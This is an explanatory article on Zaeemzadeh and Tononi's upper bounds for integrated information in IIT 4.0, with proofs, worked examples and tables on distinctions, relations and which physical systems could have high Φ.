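# Zaeemzadeh and Tononi's upper bounds on integrated information

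## Integrated information and the limits known before 2024

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004 and has since revised several times, mostly with colleagues. Its central claim is that a physical system is conscious to the extent that its parts jointly have causal power over one another that disappears when the system is divided. Φ ("big phi") measures this power. In *Upper bounds for integrated information*, Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024) asked how large the quantities that make up Φ can become in a system of N units.

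Zaeemzadeh and Tononi sought upper bounds because nobody can compute Φ exactly for a system of realistic size. The calculation requires the system's complete causal behaviour, which an experimenter would learn by putting the system into each of its possible states and observing what follows. A system of N two-state units has 2ᴺ states. The calculation also requires a search over subsets of the units and ways of cutting them apart. The number of cuts alone grows faster than exponentially with the size of the system, according to *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (2016). Zaeemzadeh and Tononi used *PyPhi* (2017), the free software for such calculations, and one set of their full computations covered systems of four to eight units. A bound requires only the number of units and perhaps a few facts about the wiring. They hope that progressively tighter bounds will yield estimates of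 Φ for different regions of the brain.

### Units, mechanisms and cuts

In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) fully set out the current version of the theory, IIT 4.0. They derive its mathematics from properties they believe every experience has, but the proofs about bounds need only the mathematics.

A system consists of units, each in state 0 or 1, which change state in discrete steps. A transition probability matrix (TPM) lists the probability of each next state of the system given each present state, so the TPM for three units has eight rows and eight columns. Each unit's next state depends only on the system's present state, so units cannot influence each other instantaneously.

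Any non-empty subset of the units, in its current state, is a candidate mechanism. The units whose past or next state it constrains form its purview. A system of eight units has 255 candidate mechanisms and as many candidate purviews. Pairing every mechanism with every purview, once for causes and once for effects, gives 130,050 pairs to examine, each with its own search over cuts.

A cut, or partition, replaces some of the causal connections with noise. Cutting the connection from unit A to unit B means averaging B's probabilities over both states of A, with equal weight on each. The units outside a mechanism are averaged over in the same way before any cut, so that their influence is not attributed to the mechanism.

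Suppose now that a mechanism, left intact, gives a certain next state of its purview the probability p, and that after the partition the same state has probability q. The integrated effect information is

φe = p · log₂(p/q), with negative values set to 0.

The logarithm, called informativeness, measures how much more likely the state is with the mechanism intact. The factor p, called selectivity, lowers the value when a mechanism spreads its influence over several possible outcomes. A negative value would mean that the separated parts make the state more likely than the whole does, so the whole adds nothing. The state used is the one for which the mechanism makes the most difference compared with chance. The results are in "ibits", which are bits weighted by a probability.

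The smallest example is one unit, in state 1, that copies its own state. With its connection to itself intact, it will certainly be in state 1 at the next step, so p = 1. The only possible cut replaces its input with a coin toss, so q = 1/2 and φe = 1 · log₂ 2 = 1. If the copying worked only nine times in ten, q would still be 1/2, but φe would fall to 0.9 · log₂ 1.8, or about 0.76.

Noise in one unit can greatly reduce a larger system's information. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2023), in *System Integrated Information*, took four fully reliable units whose 16 states each lead to a different next state. The same kind of product, measured against chance instead of against a cut, is log₂ 16 = 4 for this system. When they made one unit reach its expected state with probability only 0.6, the value dropped to 1.95, although the other three units worked as before.

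On the cause side, selectivity is the probability that the present state came from a particular earlier state, calculated by Bayes' rule with all earlier states assumed equally likely beforehand. Informativeness compares the probability of the present state given that earlier state, before and after the cut. The integrated information φ is the smaller of the cause and effect values. Albantakis and colleagues justify taking the smaller value by a principle that "nothing exists more than the least it exists". To exist, in their sense, a thing must both be affected and have effects.

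The cause and effect values can differ even without noise. When Marshall and colleagues gave one of their four reliable units the same rule as another, two different earlier states led to the same present state. The effect value fell from 4 to 3, and the cause value fell from 4 to 1.5. For the unit that copies itself, both values equal 1, so φ = 1.

There are usually many possible partitions, and the aim is to find the one that cuts the system at its weakest link. Choosing the partition with the smallest loss would tend to favor cuts that sever very little, such as one that separates a single unit from the rest. Albantakis and colleagues therefore divide the loss from each partition by the number of possible connections it severs, and call the partition with the smallest quotient the minimum partition.

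Suppose ten units form two weakly connected groups of five. Separating the groups in both directions severs 50 possible connections, while replacing the inputs of one unit severs 9. If the first cut loses 10 ibits and the second 6, dividing each loss by the number of possible connections severed gives 0.2 and 0.67, so the cut between the groups is chosen because its quotient is lower. The division is used only to choose the cut, and the system's integrated information is the undivided 10 ibits, even though the other cut loses only 6.

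### What φd, φs and Φ each measure

A mechanism's cause and effect purviews are the sets of units over which its integrated information (φ) is largest. If that φ is above zero and the mechanism's cause and effect states agree with those of the whole system, the mechanism and its purviews form a distinction with the value φd. Distinctions whose purviews share units in the same states form a relation with the value φr. A distinction can also form a relation with itself when its cause and effect purviews overlap.

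System integrated information, φs, belongs to a candidate system as a whole. The formula has the same form, but the partition now divides all the units into two or more parts and replaces each part's inputs, outputs or both with noise. The cuts are directional because a group of units that receives signals from the rest but sends none back is not really part of the system. Cutting that group's outputs changes nothing, since it has none, so φs is zero. More generally, φs is zero unless every unit can reach every other through a chain of connections. *PyPhi* contains a proof of the corresponding result for the previous version of the theory, where it saves a good deal of computation.

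Among overlapping candidates, the one with the highest φs is a complex, and only a complex counts as conscious. The theory's measure of how conscious a complex is, Φ, is the sum of φd over all its distinctions and φr over all its relations.

Two units that copy each other show all three quantities at work. Let both be in state 1.

- **φd:** Each unit fixes the other's state, which gives two distinctions with φd = 1. The pair taken together is not a third distinction, because it splits into the two single copyings without loss.
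- **φs:** Cutting one direction costs 1 ibit and severs one connection; cutting both costs 2 and severs two. The quotients tie, and in a tie the rule is to take the larger loss, so φs = 2.
- **Φ:** Each distinction has the same unit in the same state as its cause and its effect, which adds a self-relation worth 1. The two distinctions do not overlap with each other. The total is Φ = 4.

If each unit had copied only itself, the two units would not be connected, so φs would be zero and they would not form a complex.

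A larger set of units does not necessarily have a higher φs. Marshall and colleagues computed φs for every subset of an eight-unit network with noisy units. They found three complexes: one unit with a strong connection to itself (φs = 0.49), a ring-like cluster of five (0.12) and a pair (0.06). Adding any of the other three units to the cluster lowered its φs, because the added unit was only weakly connected to the cluster and cutting it off made little difference. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024), in *Shannon information and integrated information*, contrast this with Shannon information, which never decreases when a unit is added.

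A system's φs does not determine its Φ. Albantakis and colleagues compared six-unit networks that differed only in their connections. Six units in a one-way ring formed a complex with φs = 1.74, but it had only single-unit distinctions and few relations among them. A lattice of six specialised units also formed a complex, with 27 distinctions, more than 1.5 million relations and a Φ of 11,452. In a slightly modified lattice, four of the six units together had a higher φs than the whole, so the full lattice was no longer a complex, even though its own φs was positive.

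### The 2016 ceiling on Φ

The first general upper bound was for IIT 3.0, the previous version of the theory, which used a single number, Φ, both to measure a system's integrated information and to identify the complex, the set of units with the largest Φ. Φ was the distance between the system's whole set of mechanisms, with their causes and effects, before and after the cut that changed it least. The theory used the "earth mover's distance", which is roughly the amount of probability that has to be moved to turn one distribution into another, multiplied by how far it has to move.

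Marshall, Gomez-Ramirez and Tononi (2016), in *Integrated Information and State Differentiation*, bounded this quantity step by step. With N two-state units, the cause information of a mechanism is at most N/2 and its effect information less than N. Its φ, being the smaller of the two sides, is at most N/2. There are at most 2ᴺ − 1 mechanisms. If all of them exist at full strength and the cut destroys everything, the result is

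Φ ≤ (2ᴺ − 1) · 3N²/4.

The factor 3N²/4 is the largest φ, N/2, multiplied by the sum of the two information limits, N/2 + N. The ceiling is 180 for four units and about 77,000 for ten. Nearly all of the growth comes from the exponential term, which counts subsets.

Real networks apparently fall far short of the ceiling. The same paper gives a lower ceiling, (2ᴺ − 1) · N²/2, for Φ averaged over a system's states, but acknowledges that no system would reach it, since a system and all its mechanisms cannot be maximally integrated at once. It also reports small artificial networks evolved by a genetic algorithm that rewarded integrated information. For networks with four internal units, the ceiling on the average is 120 and the median found was 1.43. With three internal units, the figures are 31.5 and 1.08. These networks came from one evolutionary procedure, so networks with higher values may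 well exist, but a gap this large suggests that counting subsets and giving each its maximum is a poor guide to attainable values.

The 2016 formula does not apply to IIT 4.0, which uses a different distance measure and, more importantly, includes relations in the sum. Any set of distinctions can in principle form a relation, so the number of possible terms grows double-exponentially with N. For six units, the old upper bound is 1,701, while the six-unit lattice has a Φ of 11,452 under the new definition. This does not violate the old theorem, because the two figures are in different units of measurement, but it gives a sense of how much the scale has changed.

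### The 2023 ceiling on φs

For φs, Marshall, Grasso and colleagues proved a sharper result, that the largest loss a given partition can cause, over all possible TPMs, equals the number of possible connections it severs. The proof uses the fact that each severed connection can add at most one bit to the loss. This result also justifies dividing the loss by the number of possible connections severed when choosing the minimum partition, because the quotient is the actual loss as a fraction of the largest possible loss.

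The ceiling for a whole system follows by asking how many connections a partition can sever. Four units split into two pairs, with both directions cut, lose 2 · 2 + 2 · 2 = 8. Split into four single units, each loses its inputs from the other three, which makes 12. In general the most drastic partition severs N(N − 1) connections, every one except those from a unit to itself. Hence

φs ≤ N(N − 1).

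The two units that copy each other reach this limit, with φs = 2. The published examples with more units fall far short of it. Marshall and colleagues' most evenly connected four-unit network has φs = 0.34, where the limit is 12, and the six-unit ring has φs = 1.74, where the limit is 30. Noise explains part of the shortfall. Another part arises because φs depends on the minimum partition, which need not be the one that cuts the most connections.

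The formula applies only to systems of two or more units. For N = 1 it would give zero, but the single unit in the eight-unit network had φs = 0.49. A single unit cannot be divided into parts, and *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025), which revised the definition of φs, makes explicit the convention that a single unit is irreducible by definition.

A limit on φs does not limit Φ, because φs is not one of the terms summed to give Φ. Much less was known about those terms. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi credit Leonardo Barbosa and colleagues with showing that adding reliable units can raise the integrated information of a single distinction. It was not yet known how far it could rise, or whether all the distinctions in a system could reach their maximum together.

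## How much integrated information the parts of a system can have

Zaeemzadeh and Tononi proved that a single mechanism's integrated information cannot exceed the number of possible connections between the mechanism and its purview. They also proved that the mechanisms of a system with more than one unit cannot all reach their upper bounds at the same time. Both results concern φd, the part of Φ that comes from distinctions.

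The proofs assume, as IIT 4.0 does, that units have two states, time moves in discrete steps, and uniform noise replaces cut connections. They also assume that the units' next states are independent given the system's present state, so the probability of a joint next state is the product of the single-unit probabilities. The restriction to two states is a convenience. Averaging over an input with k states can divide a probability by at most k, so the limit per connection would be log₂ k bits instead of one.

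The upper bounds hold in every state of a system, but Zaeemzadeh and Tononi report only the highest value each system reaches in any state. A system that reaches a bound in one state can have no integrated information in another.

### At most one bit per connection

Suppose a unit Z receives input from A and B, both now 0, and will be 0 at the next step with probability p. If B's state is unknown, the probability becomes the average of p and p′, where p′ is the probability when A is 0 and B is 1. Since p′ cannot be negative, the average is at least p/2. Not knowing the state of one input can therefore at most halve the probability, and not knowing the states of k inputs can at most divide it by 2ᵏ, which is Lemma 1. The probability is exactly halved only if p′ = 0, meaning that when A is 0, Z cannot be 0 at the next step unless B is also 0.

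Lemma 2 extends the argument to purviews of several units. The joint probability is a product, so its logarithm is a sum with one term for each purview unit. A partition that severs three connections to one purview unit and two to another can reduce the logarithm by at most 3 + 2 = 5 bits. In general, the reduction is at most one bit per severed connection. This bound holds for any set of severed connections, even one that is not a valid partition in IIT.

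A mechanism of |M| units and a purview of |Z| units have |M||Z| possible connections between them, and no partition can sever more than that. The integrated information is the logarithm multiplied by selectivity, which is a probability and so at most 1. Theorem 1 follows:

φ(m, Z) ≤ |M||Z|.

The same limit applies to causes and effects because their formulas contain the same kind of logarithm. A pair of units with a purview of three units can have at most 2 × 3 = 6 ibits. A unit that copies itself reaches its limit of 1 ibit. The limit on φs is derived in the same way, but uses the number of connections that a system partition can sever instead of |M||Z|.

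The ceilings do not depend on the exact measure of difference. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi considered pointwise mutual information, which keeps the logarithm and drops the selectivity factor. The lemmas bound the logarithm by itself, so the ceilings stay the same. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm over all states of the purview instead of using a single state, also has a maximum of one bit per severed connection. A third variant counts decreases in probability as well as increases. A decrease can contribute at most log₂(e)/e, or about 0.53, which is less than the smallest ceiling of 1.

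### Adding up the ceilings

In the most favourable case, every mechanism has the whole system as its purview and a φ of |M|N. Each unit belongs to half of the 2ᴺ subsets of the system, so the sizes of all subsets add up to N · 2ᴺ⁻¹. Multiplying by N gives

Σφd ≤ (N²/2) · 2ᴺ.

A lower ceiling applies if no two mechanisms may have the same purview, a case that earlier work on the experience of space had examined. The sum of |M||Z| is then largest when each mechanism has a purview of its own size. For example, a one-unit mechanism with a three-unit purview and a three-unit mechanism with a one-unit purview have ceilings of 3 + 3 = 6, while matching the sizes gives 1 + 9 = 10. The total is therefore at most the sum of |M|² over all mechanisms. To evaluate it, note that |M|² is the number of ordered pairs of units in M, counting each unit's pair with itself. There are N self-pairs, each in 2ᴺ⁻¹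 subsets, and N(N − 1) pairs of different units, each in 2ᴺ⁻² subsets. This gives

Σφd ≤ (N(N + 1)/4) · 2ᴺ.

For eight units, the two formulas give 8,192 and 4,608. By comparison, the state of eight binary units carries at most 8 bits of Shannon information. The quadratic factor in each formula comes from the number of connections and the exponential factor from the number of subsets.

### Why the mechanisms cannot all reach their ceilings

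To reach |M||Z|, a mechanism must fix the state of its purview with certainty, because any selectivity below 1 reduces the product. The probability that a mechanism gives to a purview unit's state is an average over all the states of the units outside the mechanism, and this average is 1 only if every probability in it is 1. So the purview unit must go into the specified state from each of the 2^(N−|M|) system states in which the mechanism is in its present state. These make up a fraction 1/2^|M| of all system states, so even with nothing known about the present state, the unit will be in the specified state with probability at least 1/2^|M|.

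A larger mechanism that contains M and shares this purview unit cannot also reach its own ceiling. It would need each of its connections to the unit to be worth a full bit. The unit's probability with all connections cut would then have to be lower than 1/2^|M| by a factor of two for each additional unit in the larger mechanism. But that probability cannot be lower than 1/2^|M|, so the shared unit contributes at most |M| bits. Nor can a subset of M that shares a purview unit with M reach its ceiling, because M could then not have reached its own. Theorem 2 therefore states that when a mechanism reaches its ceiling, no subset or superset that shares purview units with it can do the same.

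Mechanisms that contain one another could avoid the conflict only by having separate purviews, but a system has far too few non-overlapping purviews for all its mechanisms. A system with more than one unit therefore cannot reach the sum given by either formula. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi describe this as a tension between the parts and the whole. If every unit copies itself, each single-unit mechanism reaches its maximum φ of 1, but every larger mechanism has φ = 0 because it does only what its units do separately, so the sum is just N.

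Theorem 2 does not cover mechanisms of equal size, since neither of two such mechanisms can contain the other. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi therefore studied systems in which every mechanism of K units specifies its own next state with certainty. Suppose all units are 0 and the specified next state is also 0. Each unit belongs to many mechanisms of size K, and each mechanism must guarantee that the unit will be 0, so the unit must become 0 whenever it and at least K − 1 others are 0. To make φ as large as possible, the unit should become 1 in all other cases, since this makes the state 0 as unlikely as possible once connections are cut.

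Under this rule, a unit's connection to itself contributes exactly one bit, because a unit that is now 1 always stays 1. A lateral connection, which links different units, contributes less, because if one of the other units is unknown, a 0 elsewhere in the system may take its place. The minimum partition has the smallest loss per severed connection, so it will not sever every connection when some contribute less than others. Therefore, no mechanism of size K reaches its ceiling of K² when 1 < K < N (Theorem 3). The ceiling can be reached at K = 1, because the mechanisms do not overlap, and at K = N, because there is only one mechanism.

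The construction's symmetry also makes it easy to compute, because only about K/2 + 1 partitions can be the minimum. One removes a single unit of the mechanism from all purview units, and the others divide the mechanism in two while leaving every self-connection in place.

### Three units

Let A, B and C all be 0. For K = 2, each unit's next state is 0 exactly when it and at least one other unit are 0. The pair AB then determines its own next state with certainty, so p = 1. There are two partitions to compare.

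- **Severing the two lateral connections:** With only its own state known, A will be 0 unless B and C are both 1, which has a probability of 1/4. The probability for A is therefore 3/4, and so is the probability for B. The loss is 2 · log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.83, or 0.42 per connection.
- **Removing A from the mechanism:** Unit A now depends on B alone and will be 0 with probability 1/2, while B keeps its own state and has a probability of 3/4. The loss is 1 + 0.42 = 1.42, or 0.71 per connection.

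Severing the lateral connections loses less per connection, so φe is 0.83. The ceiling for a pair that specifies itself is 4.

For K = 3, a unit becomes 0 only if all three are 0. Severing each connection now loses exactly one bit, so all partitions of the mechanism ABC tie, even though the valid ones sever from three to nine connections. Albantakis and colleagues resolve ties between partitions of whole systems by taking the larger loss, and PyPhi's documentation gives the same rule for mechanisms. This rule makes φe = 9, which equals the ceiling. Taking the smallest loss instead would give 3.

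Zaeemzadeh and Tononi turned these values into a tighter, numerical bound on the sum. For each size K, they took the φe that the construction gives to a mechanism of that size and multiplied it by the number of such mechanisms. For three units the bound is

3 · 1 + 3 · 0.83 + 9 ≈ 14.5,

compared with 36 and 24 from the two formulas. The system behind this figure is hypothetical, because the three terms come from three different TPMs.

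An actual system can come fairly close to the upper bound. Under the rule for K = 3, ABC has 9 ibits. Each pair leaves the third unit unknown, so any given unit is 0 with probability 1/2, compared with 1/8 when all its connections are cut. Each pair therefore has 1/2 · log₂ 4 = 1 ibit, and each single unit has 1/4 · log₂ 2 = 0.25 ibits. The cause values are at least as large, so the sum is 9 + 3 · 1 + 3 · 0.25 = 12.75 ibits. When every unit copies itself, the sum is 3 ibits.

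In the same system, φ depends strongly on the current state. If all three units are 1, knowing any one of them is enough to predict that all three will be 1 at the next step. The mechanism ABC then adds nothing to its parts, and its φ falls from 9 to 0.

It also shows that Theorem 2 depends on selectivity. Without that factor, as in pointwise mutual information, a single unit would have log₂((1/64)/(1/512)) = 3 over the purview ABC, and a pair would have 6. Every mechanism would reach its ceiling, and the sum would be exactly 36. Using pointwise mutual information therefore leaves only the ceilings unchanged, although Zaeemzadeh and Tononi write that it leaves their results unchanged. The conflict between a mechanism and its subsets arises because IIT penalises uncertainty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence also requires certainty for its maximum, so Theorem 2 holds for that measure.

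### How the sum grows, and how close systems come

The gap between the formulas and the numerical bound widens quickly with the number of units:

| Units (N) | (N²/2) · 2ᴺ | (N(N + 1)/4) · 2ᴺ | Numerical bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 | 24 | 14.5 |
| 4 | 128 | 80 | 29.6 |
| 6 | 1,152 | 672 | 101 |
| 8 | 8,192 | 4,608 | 319 |

For eight units, the larger formula allows an average of 32 ibits for each of the 255 mechanisms, while the numerical bound allows 1.25. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi found that the numerical bound grows almost exactly as 2ᴺ, without the quadratic factor. The sum therefore grows mainly because larger systems have more mechanisms, while the average mechanism does not become more integrated.

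Most of the sum comes from mechanisms of intermediate size, which are the most numerous. In a system of twelve units, the 792 mechanisms of size 7 contribute more than those of any other size. There are 924 mechanisms of size 6, but each can have only about 0.8 ibits under the construction, compared with about 2.2 for size 7.

To see how close actual systems come to the bound, Zaeemzadeh and Tononi used PyPhi to compute the full sum of φ for the construction with four to eight units. For each number of units N, they built N TPMs, one for every value of K. The best of these came very close to the numerical bound, and in the larger systems the best K was near N/2. The sum of φ was the same as the sum of φe, so the cause side did not lower the totals.

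They then compared four kinds of TPM:

- the construction itself;
- random deterministic TPMs, filled with 0s and 1s, where the proportion of 1s was itself random;
- random nondeterministic TPMs, with each entry drawn uniformly between 0 and 1;
- the decoder of the (7,4) Hamming code, a classic error-correcting code, as a system of seven units that moves from any state to the nearest valid codeword.

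Zaeemzadeh and Tononi included the Hamming decoder because earlier work had suggested it as a good candidate for high integrated information. For the two random kinds, they reported the highest sum in 100 runs.

No system exceeded the numerical bound, and the sum for the construction grew at a rate close to 2ᴺ. Deterministic systems generally had higher sums than nondeterministic ones, as one would expect from the proofs, since a mechanism needs selectivity close to 1 to have a large φ, and selectivity of exactly 1 requires entries of 0 or 1 in the TPM. This advantage applies to the parts of a system and not necessarily to the whole. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) points out that, under a later definition, φs can be zero in a deterministic system.

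Zaeemzadeh and Tononi suggest, without proof, that the numerical bound might hold for every system. Their derivation covers only systems in which every mechanism has itself as its purview and specifies it with certainty. Other mechanisms can exceed the values used in the bound. In the three-unit system with K = 3, for instance, each pair has 1 ibit, while the value used in the bound is 0.83. The total stays below 14.5 only because each single unit has less than the 1 ibit used in the bound. A general proof would have to show that such excesses are always offset by shortfalls at least as large elsewhere in the system.

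The experiments are weak evidence for the conjecture. A deterministic TPM for eight units has 2,048 independent binary entries, one for each unit in each system state. There are therefore 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible TPMs, and a hundred random draws are unlikely to include an exceptional one. The random systems also had lower sums than the construction, so a system designed for the purpose would test the conjecture better than more random draws.

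## Relations among the parts and the growth of Φ

The sum of φd over a system's distinctions can grow only a little faster than 2ᴺ. The sum of φr over its relations can grow far faster, because any set of distinctions whose purviews all overlap forms a relation. When a system has many overlapping distinctions, nearly all of its Φ comes from relations.

### How many relations there can be

N units have 2ᴺ − 1 non-empty subsets, and each may be the mechanism of a distinction. Any non-empty set of distinctions may form a relation, so a system can have up to 2^(2ᴺ − 1) − 1 relations. This maximum is 127 for three units, 32,767 for four and about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ for ten. Each additional unit roughly squares the maximum and then doubles it.

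A small example from Albantakis and colleagues shows how quickly overlaps multiply. A system has four distinctions, whose effects are on the units a, b and c separately and on all three together. If only effects are counted, there are three relations, each between a distinction with an effect on one unit and the distinction with an effect on all three. Adding two distinctions, with effects on the pairs ab and bc, raises the number of relations to 17, of which ten are between two distinctions, six are among three and one is among four.

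In their six-unit lattice, the 27 distinctions could form about 134 million sets. Only about 1% of these sets, or more than 1.5 million, overlap in the way a relation requires. Distinctions can contribute at most 1,152 ibits to the lattice's Φ of 11,452, so relations must contribute at least 10,300. The average relation has less than 0.008 ibits, so their total is large only because there are so many of them. In the one-way ring of six units, which has few relations, Φ is only 7.65.

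Φ can also change while the number of distinctions stays the same. Albantakis and colleagues studied a five-unit network with 23 distinctions and 13,740 relations. When they switched one unit from on to off, the network still had 23 distinctions but fewer relations and a lower Φ.

### The integrated information of a relation

For a relation among two or more distinctions, the formula is

φr = (number of units in the overlap) × (smallest value of φd/|z|).

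Here |z| is the number of units in a distinction's cause and effect purviews combined. A unit in both purviews counts once if they specify the same state for it and twice if they specify different states. The overlap consists of the units that all the distinctions share in the same state.

The formula spreads each distinction's φd evenly over its purview units. Separating a distinction from the relation loses the part of its φd that lies on the overlap, and IIT defines φr as the smallest such loss. Suppose one distinction has φd = 6 over three units, or 2 per unit, and another has φd = 1 over two units, or 0.5 per unit. If they share one unit, φr is 0.5. If they share two, φr is 1, the second distinction's entire φd. Increasing the first distinction's φd would change neither value.

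The overlap cannot contain more units than any of the purviews involved, so φr cannot exceed the smallest φd in the relation. The φr of a self-relation is also at most the φd of its distinction. Together, the self-relations therefore add no more to Φ than the distinctions do, and the rapid growth must come from relations among two or more distinctions.

### A bound in three steps

Zaeemzadeh and Tononi first rewrite the sum of φr so that they do not have to list every relation. Since φr is the number of units in the overlap multiplied by a ratio, they can assign that ratio once to each of those units and then add up the ratios unit by unit.

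Take one unit in one state, and suppose that n distinctions have it in their purviews. Order their ratios φd/|z| from smallest to largest as r₁, r₂, …, rₙ. Any two or more of these distinctions form a relation, and the relation's credit at this unit is the smallest ratio among them. The ratio rᵢ is the smallest whenever distinction i appears with at least one distinction later in the order and none earlier. There are 2^(n−i) − 1 such sets, so the credits at this unit add up to

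r₁(2^(n−1) − 1) + r₂(2^(n−2) − 1) + … + rₙ(2⁰ − 1).

With ratios of 1, 2 and 3, for example, the sum is 1 · 3 + 2 · 1 + 3 · 0 = 5. Three relations include the weakest distinction and have a credit of 1 each, and the remaining pair has a credit of 2, so listing the relations also gives 5. With 20 distinctions, the formula adds 20 terms instead of more than a million. Adding the results for every unit in every state gives the exact sum of φr for all relations except self-relations.

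The second step is to ask how large the sum at one unit can be if the ratios have a fixed total S. The smallest ratio has the largest weight and the largest ratio has a weight of zero, so it pays to move φd from strong distinctions to weak ones until all the ratios are equal. If the ratios in the example were 2, 2 and 2 instead of 1, 2 and 3, the sum would rise from 5 to 8. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi prove the general result by linear programming, a method for maximising a weighted sum under linear constraints. The maximum is

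(S/n) · (2ⁿ − 1 − n),

which is the average ratio multiplied by the number of sets with at least two distinctions.

Finally, they insert the largest conceivable values of n and S. No more than 2ᴺ − 1 distinctions can share a unit. A mechanism's φd is at most its own size multiplied by the size of its effect purview, so its ratio is at most its own size. The sizes of all the mechanisms add up to (N/2) · 2ᴺ, which is therefore the limit on S. Adding over N units with two states each gives a bound on the sum of φr that grows as

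N² · 2^(2ᴺ).

This bound limits the rate of growth but is far from tight, because the distinctions of a system cannot all reach their maximum φd together. For three units, the full formula gives about 1,270 ibits. A simpler calculation, multiplying the 127 possible relations by the largest possible φd, which is 9, gives a smaller upper bound of 1,143. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi note that this shortcut gives the same growth rate. The longer derivation is useful mainly for its second step, which applies to any system whose n and S are known. A better general limit on S would tighten the bound, but they leave finding one as an open problem.

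The factor N² can be reduced to N. A single-unit mechanism has a φd of at most N, so any relation that includes one has a φr of at most N. Only one in 2ᴺ possible sets of distinctions lacks a single-unit mechanism, and these sets are too few to affect the growth rate even if each has a φr of N². The improvement is negligible compared with the double exponential, which comes entirely from the number of relations.

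### Why large purviews matter more than large φd

In the formula from the second step, S is a multiplier, so doubling the φd of every distinction doubles the maximum. Because n is an exponent, going from 10 to 11 distinctions at a unit raises the maximum by 83%, even with no increase in S. A distinction with a larger purview counts towards n at more units, so enlarging purviews can increase the sum of φr even if φd stays the same.

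Zaeemzadeh and Tononi calculated the sum of φr that goes with each of their three bounds on the sum of φd. For the first formula, every purview is the whole system, and for the second, every mechanism has only itself as its purview. Their method gives the following sums for four units, without self-relations:

| Case | Sum of φd | Distinctions sharing each unit | Sum of φr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system as purview | 128 | 15 | 139,256 |
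| Mechanism as its own purview | 80 | 8 | 1,512 |
| Numerical bound | 29.6 | 15 | 12,949 |

The numerical bound is well below the second case for distinctions, but it is more than eight times as high for relations because 15 distinctions, rather than 8, share each unit. The gap for relations widens rapidly as units are added. With eight units, 255 distinctions share each unit in the numerical bound and 128 in the second case, so the number of possible relations at a unit differs by a factor of about 10³⁸.

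This reversal depends on an extra assumption that Zaeemzadeh and Tononi made to calculate the relations: every distinction has the whole system as its cause purview, which makes all the distinctions overlap. The φd values in the numerical bound come from mechanisms that are their own effect purviews. If each mechanism were also its own cause purview, the numerical bound would be below the second case for relations too, because the purviews would be the same and no φd would be larger. The comparison shows how much purview size matters, but not that systems with those φd values would have such large purviews.

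With four units, the weakest distinctions strongly affect the total. In the numerical bound, these are the distinctions of the two-unit mechanisms, which have only 0.39 ibits each. More than 98% of the relations among two or more distinctions include at least one of them, so the φr of those relations cannot exceed 0.39. The four-unit mechanism has 16 ibits, but this high value does not raise the sum of φr, because every other distinction in its relations is weaker.

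Zaeemzadeh and Tononi also computed the sum of φr for actual systems. In the systems they constructed for high selectivity, the sum grew faster than exponentially and came very close to the numerical bound on their plot. But the plot's double-logarithmic scale makes very large differences look small. The gap between 10⁷⁰ and 10⁷⁶, for example, takes up only about 2% of the distance from 10² to 10⁷⁶. The plot is therefore good evidence about the type of growth, but it only weakly supports the claim that the bound is close to the true values.

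### From purviews to wiring

Zaeemzadeh and Tononi suggest that densely connected, grid-like systems would have large purviews and equal ratios. Dense connections help because a mechanism can constrain only units that it influences or that influence it. A regular grid helps because many of its subsets are shifted copies of one another. If the copies have the same connections and are in the same state, they have purviews of the same size and the same φd. Random wiring produces few such copies, and Zaeemzadeh and Tononi conclude that randomly connected systems cannot have very large sums of φr.

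This is a plausibility argument, not a theorem. The proof shows that equal ratios give the maximum sum for a given n and S, but unequal ratios need not give a small one. Every relation's credit at a unit is at least the smallest ratio there. If that ratio is a thousandth of the average, the sum is at least a thousandth of the maximum, and about ten more distinctions with similar ratios would make up the difference. An irregular network with more overlapping distinctions could therefore have a larger sum of φr than a regular one.

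A grid's symmetry does not guarantee equal ratios, which require φd to be proportional to purview size across all the distinctions that share a unit. The symmetry relates the φd of one pair of adjacent units to that of another such pair along the grid, but not to that of two distant units or a group of five. Dense connections do not guarantee large purviews, because IIT selects the purview with the highest φ, and that purview may be small. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi acknowledge that increasing the number of distinctions that share a unit may reduce S, although they expect the larger number to outweigh this in most cases.

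Zaeemzadeh and Tononi's experiments did not compare grids with randomly wired systems. In their random systems, each unit could depend on every other. In the high-selectivity construction, all units follow the same rule, and each depends equally on all the others, except in the case where each unit copies itself. The construction is therefore regular like a grid but has no local neighbourhoods. A direct test would compare a lattice with randomly rewired versions that have the same number of connections per unit.

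Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, calls the claim about grids a "well-motivated conjecture". The paper also uses the rewritten sum to obtain a lower bound on Φ. If F distinctions share a unit in the same state, and each has a ratio of at least c, then

Φ ≥ (2^F − 1 − F) · c.

This holds for any wiring, so the hard part is proving that many distinctions share a unit. Mayeux proved this for a sparse ring. The ring's Φ provably becomes very large, but it apparently grows only as 2 to a power of order N². Φ can grow double-exponentially only if the number of distinctions sharing a unit grows exponentially with N.

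## Which physical systems could have high Φ

Zaeemzadeh and Tononi expect "hyper-astronomical" values of Φ in systems whose architecture allows many units to form a single complex. They conjecture that the densely connected lattice of neurons in the posterior-central cortex is such a system. They expect only very low values for the cerebellum, computers and much of the prefrontal cortex. A difference this large would allow IIT to attribute some consciousness to many things but very little to most of them.

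The upper bounds do not establish either claim. The bound is enormous for any system of a million units, whether it is a lattice of neurons, part of a cerebellum or a chip. As Zaeemzadeh and Tononi point out, the bounds also apply to systems that are not complexes and therefore, according to IIT, not conscious.

The upper bounds rule out high Φ only in very small complexes. The bound is about 1,300 ibits for three units but exceeds 10³⁰⁷ for ten. The bounds therefore do not establish, even for ten units, Zaeemzadeh and Tononi's statement that small complexes "necessarily" have very low values of Φ.

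### Computers

The argument about computers depends on φs. A network has a fault line where a cut between two groups of units loses little information, and a network with fault lines tends to break into smaller complexes. Marshall and colleagues examined one series of candidate systems in which each added unit increased the information that the system specified as a whole. But φs reached its maximum only with the fifth unit, because every smaller candidate had a fault line.

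Fault lines depend on a system's wiring, which cannot always be inferred from its behaviour. Albantakis and colleagues compared three networks of three units each that behave identically and go through equivalent sequences of internal states, but differ in their complexes and in Φ. In one, unit A sends connections to B and C but receives none back, so φs is zero for the whole network, which splits into two complexes with little Φ.

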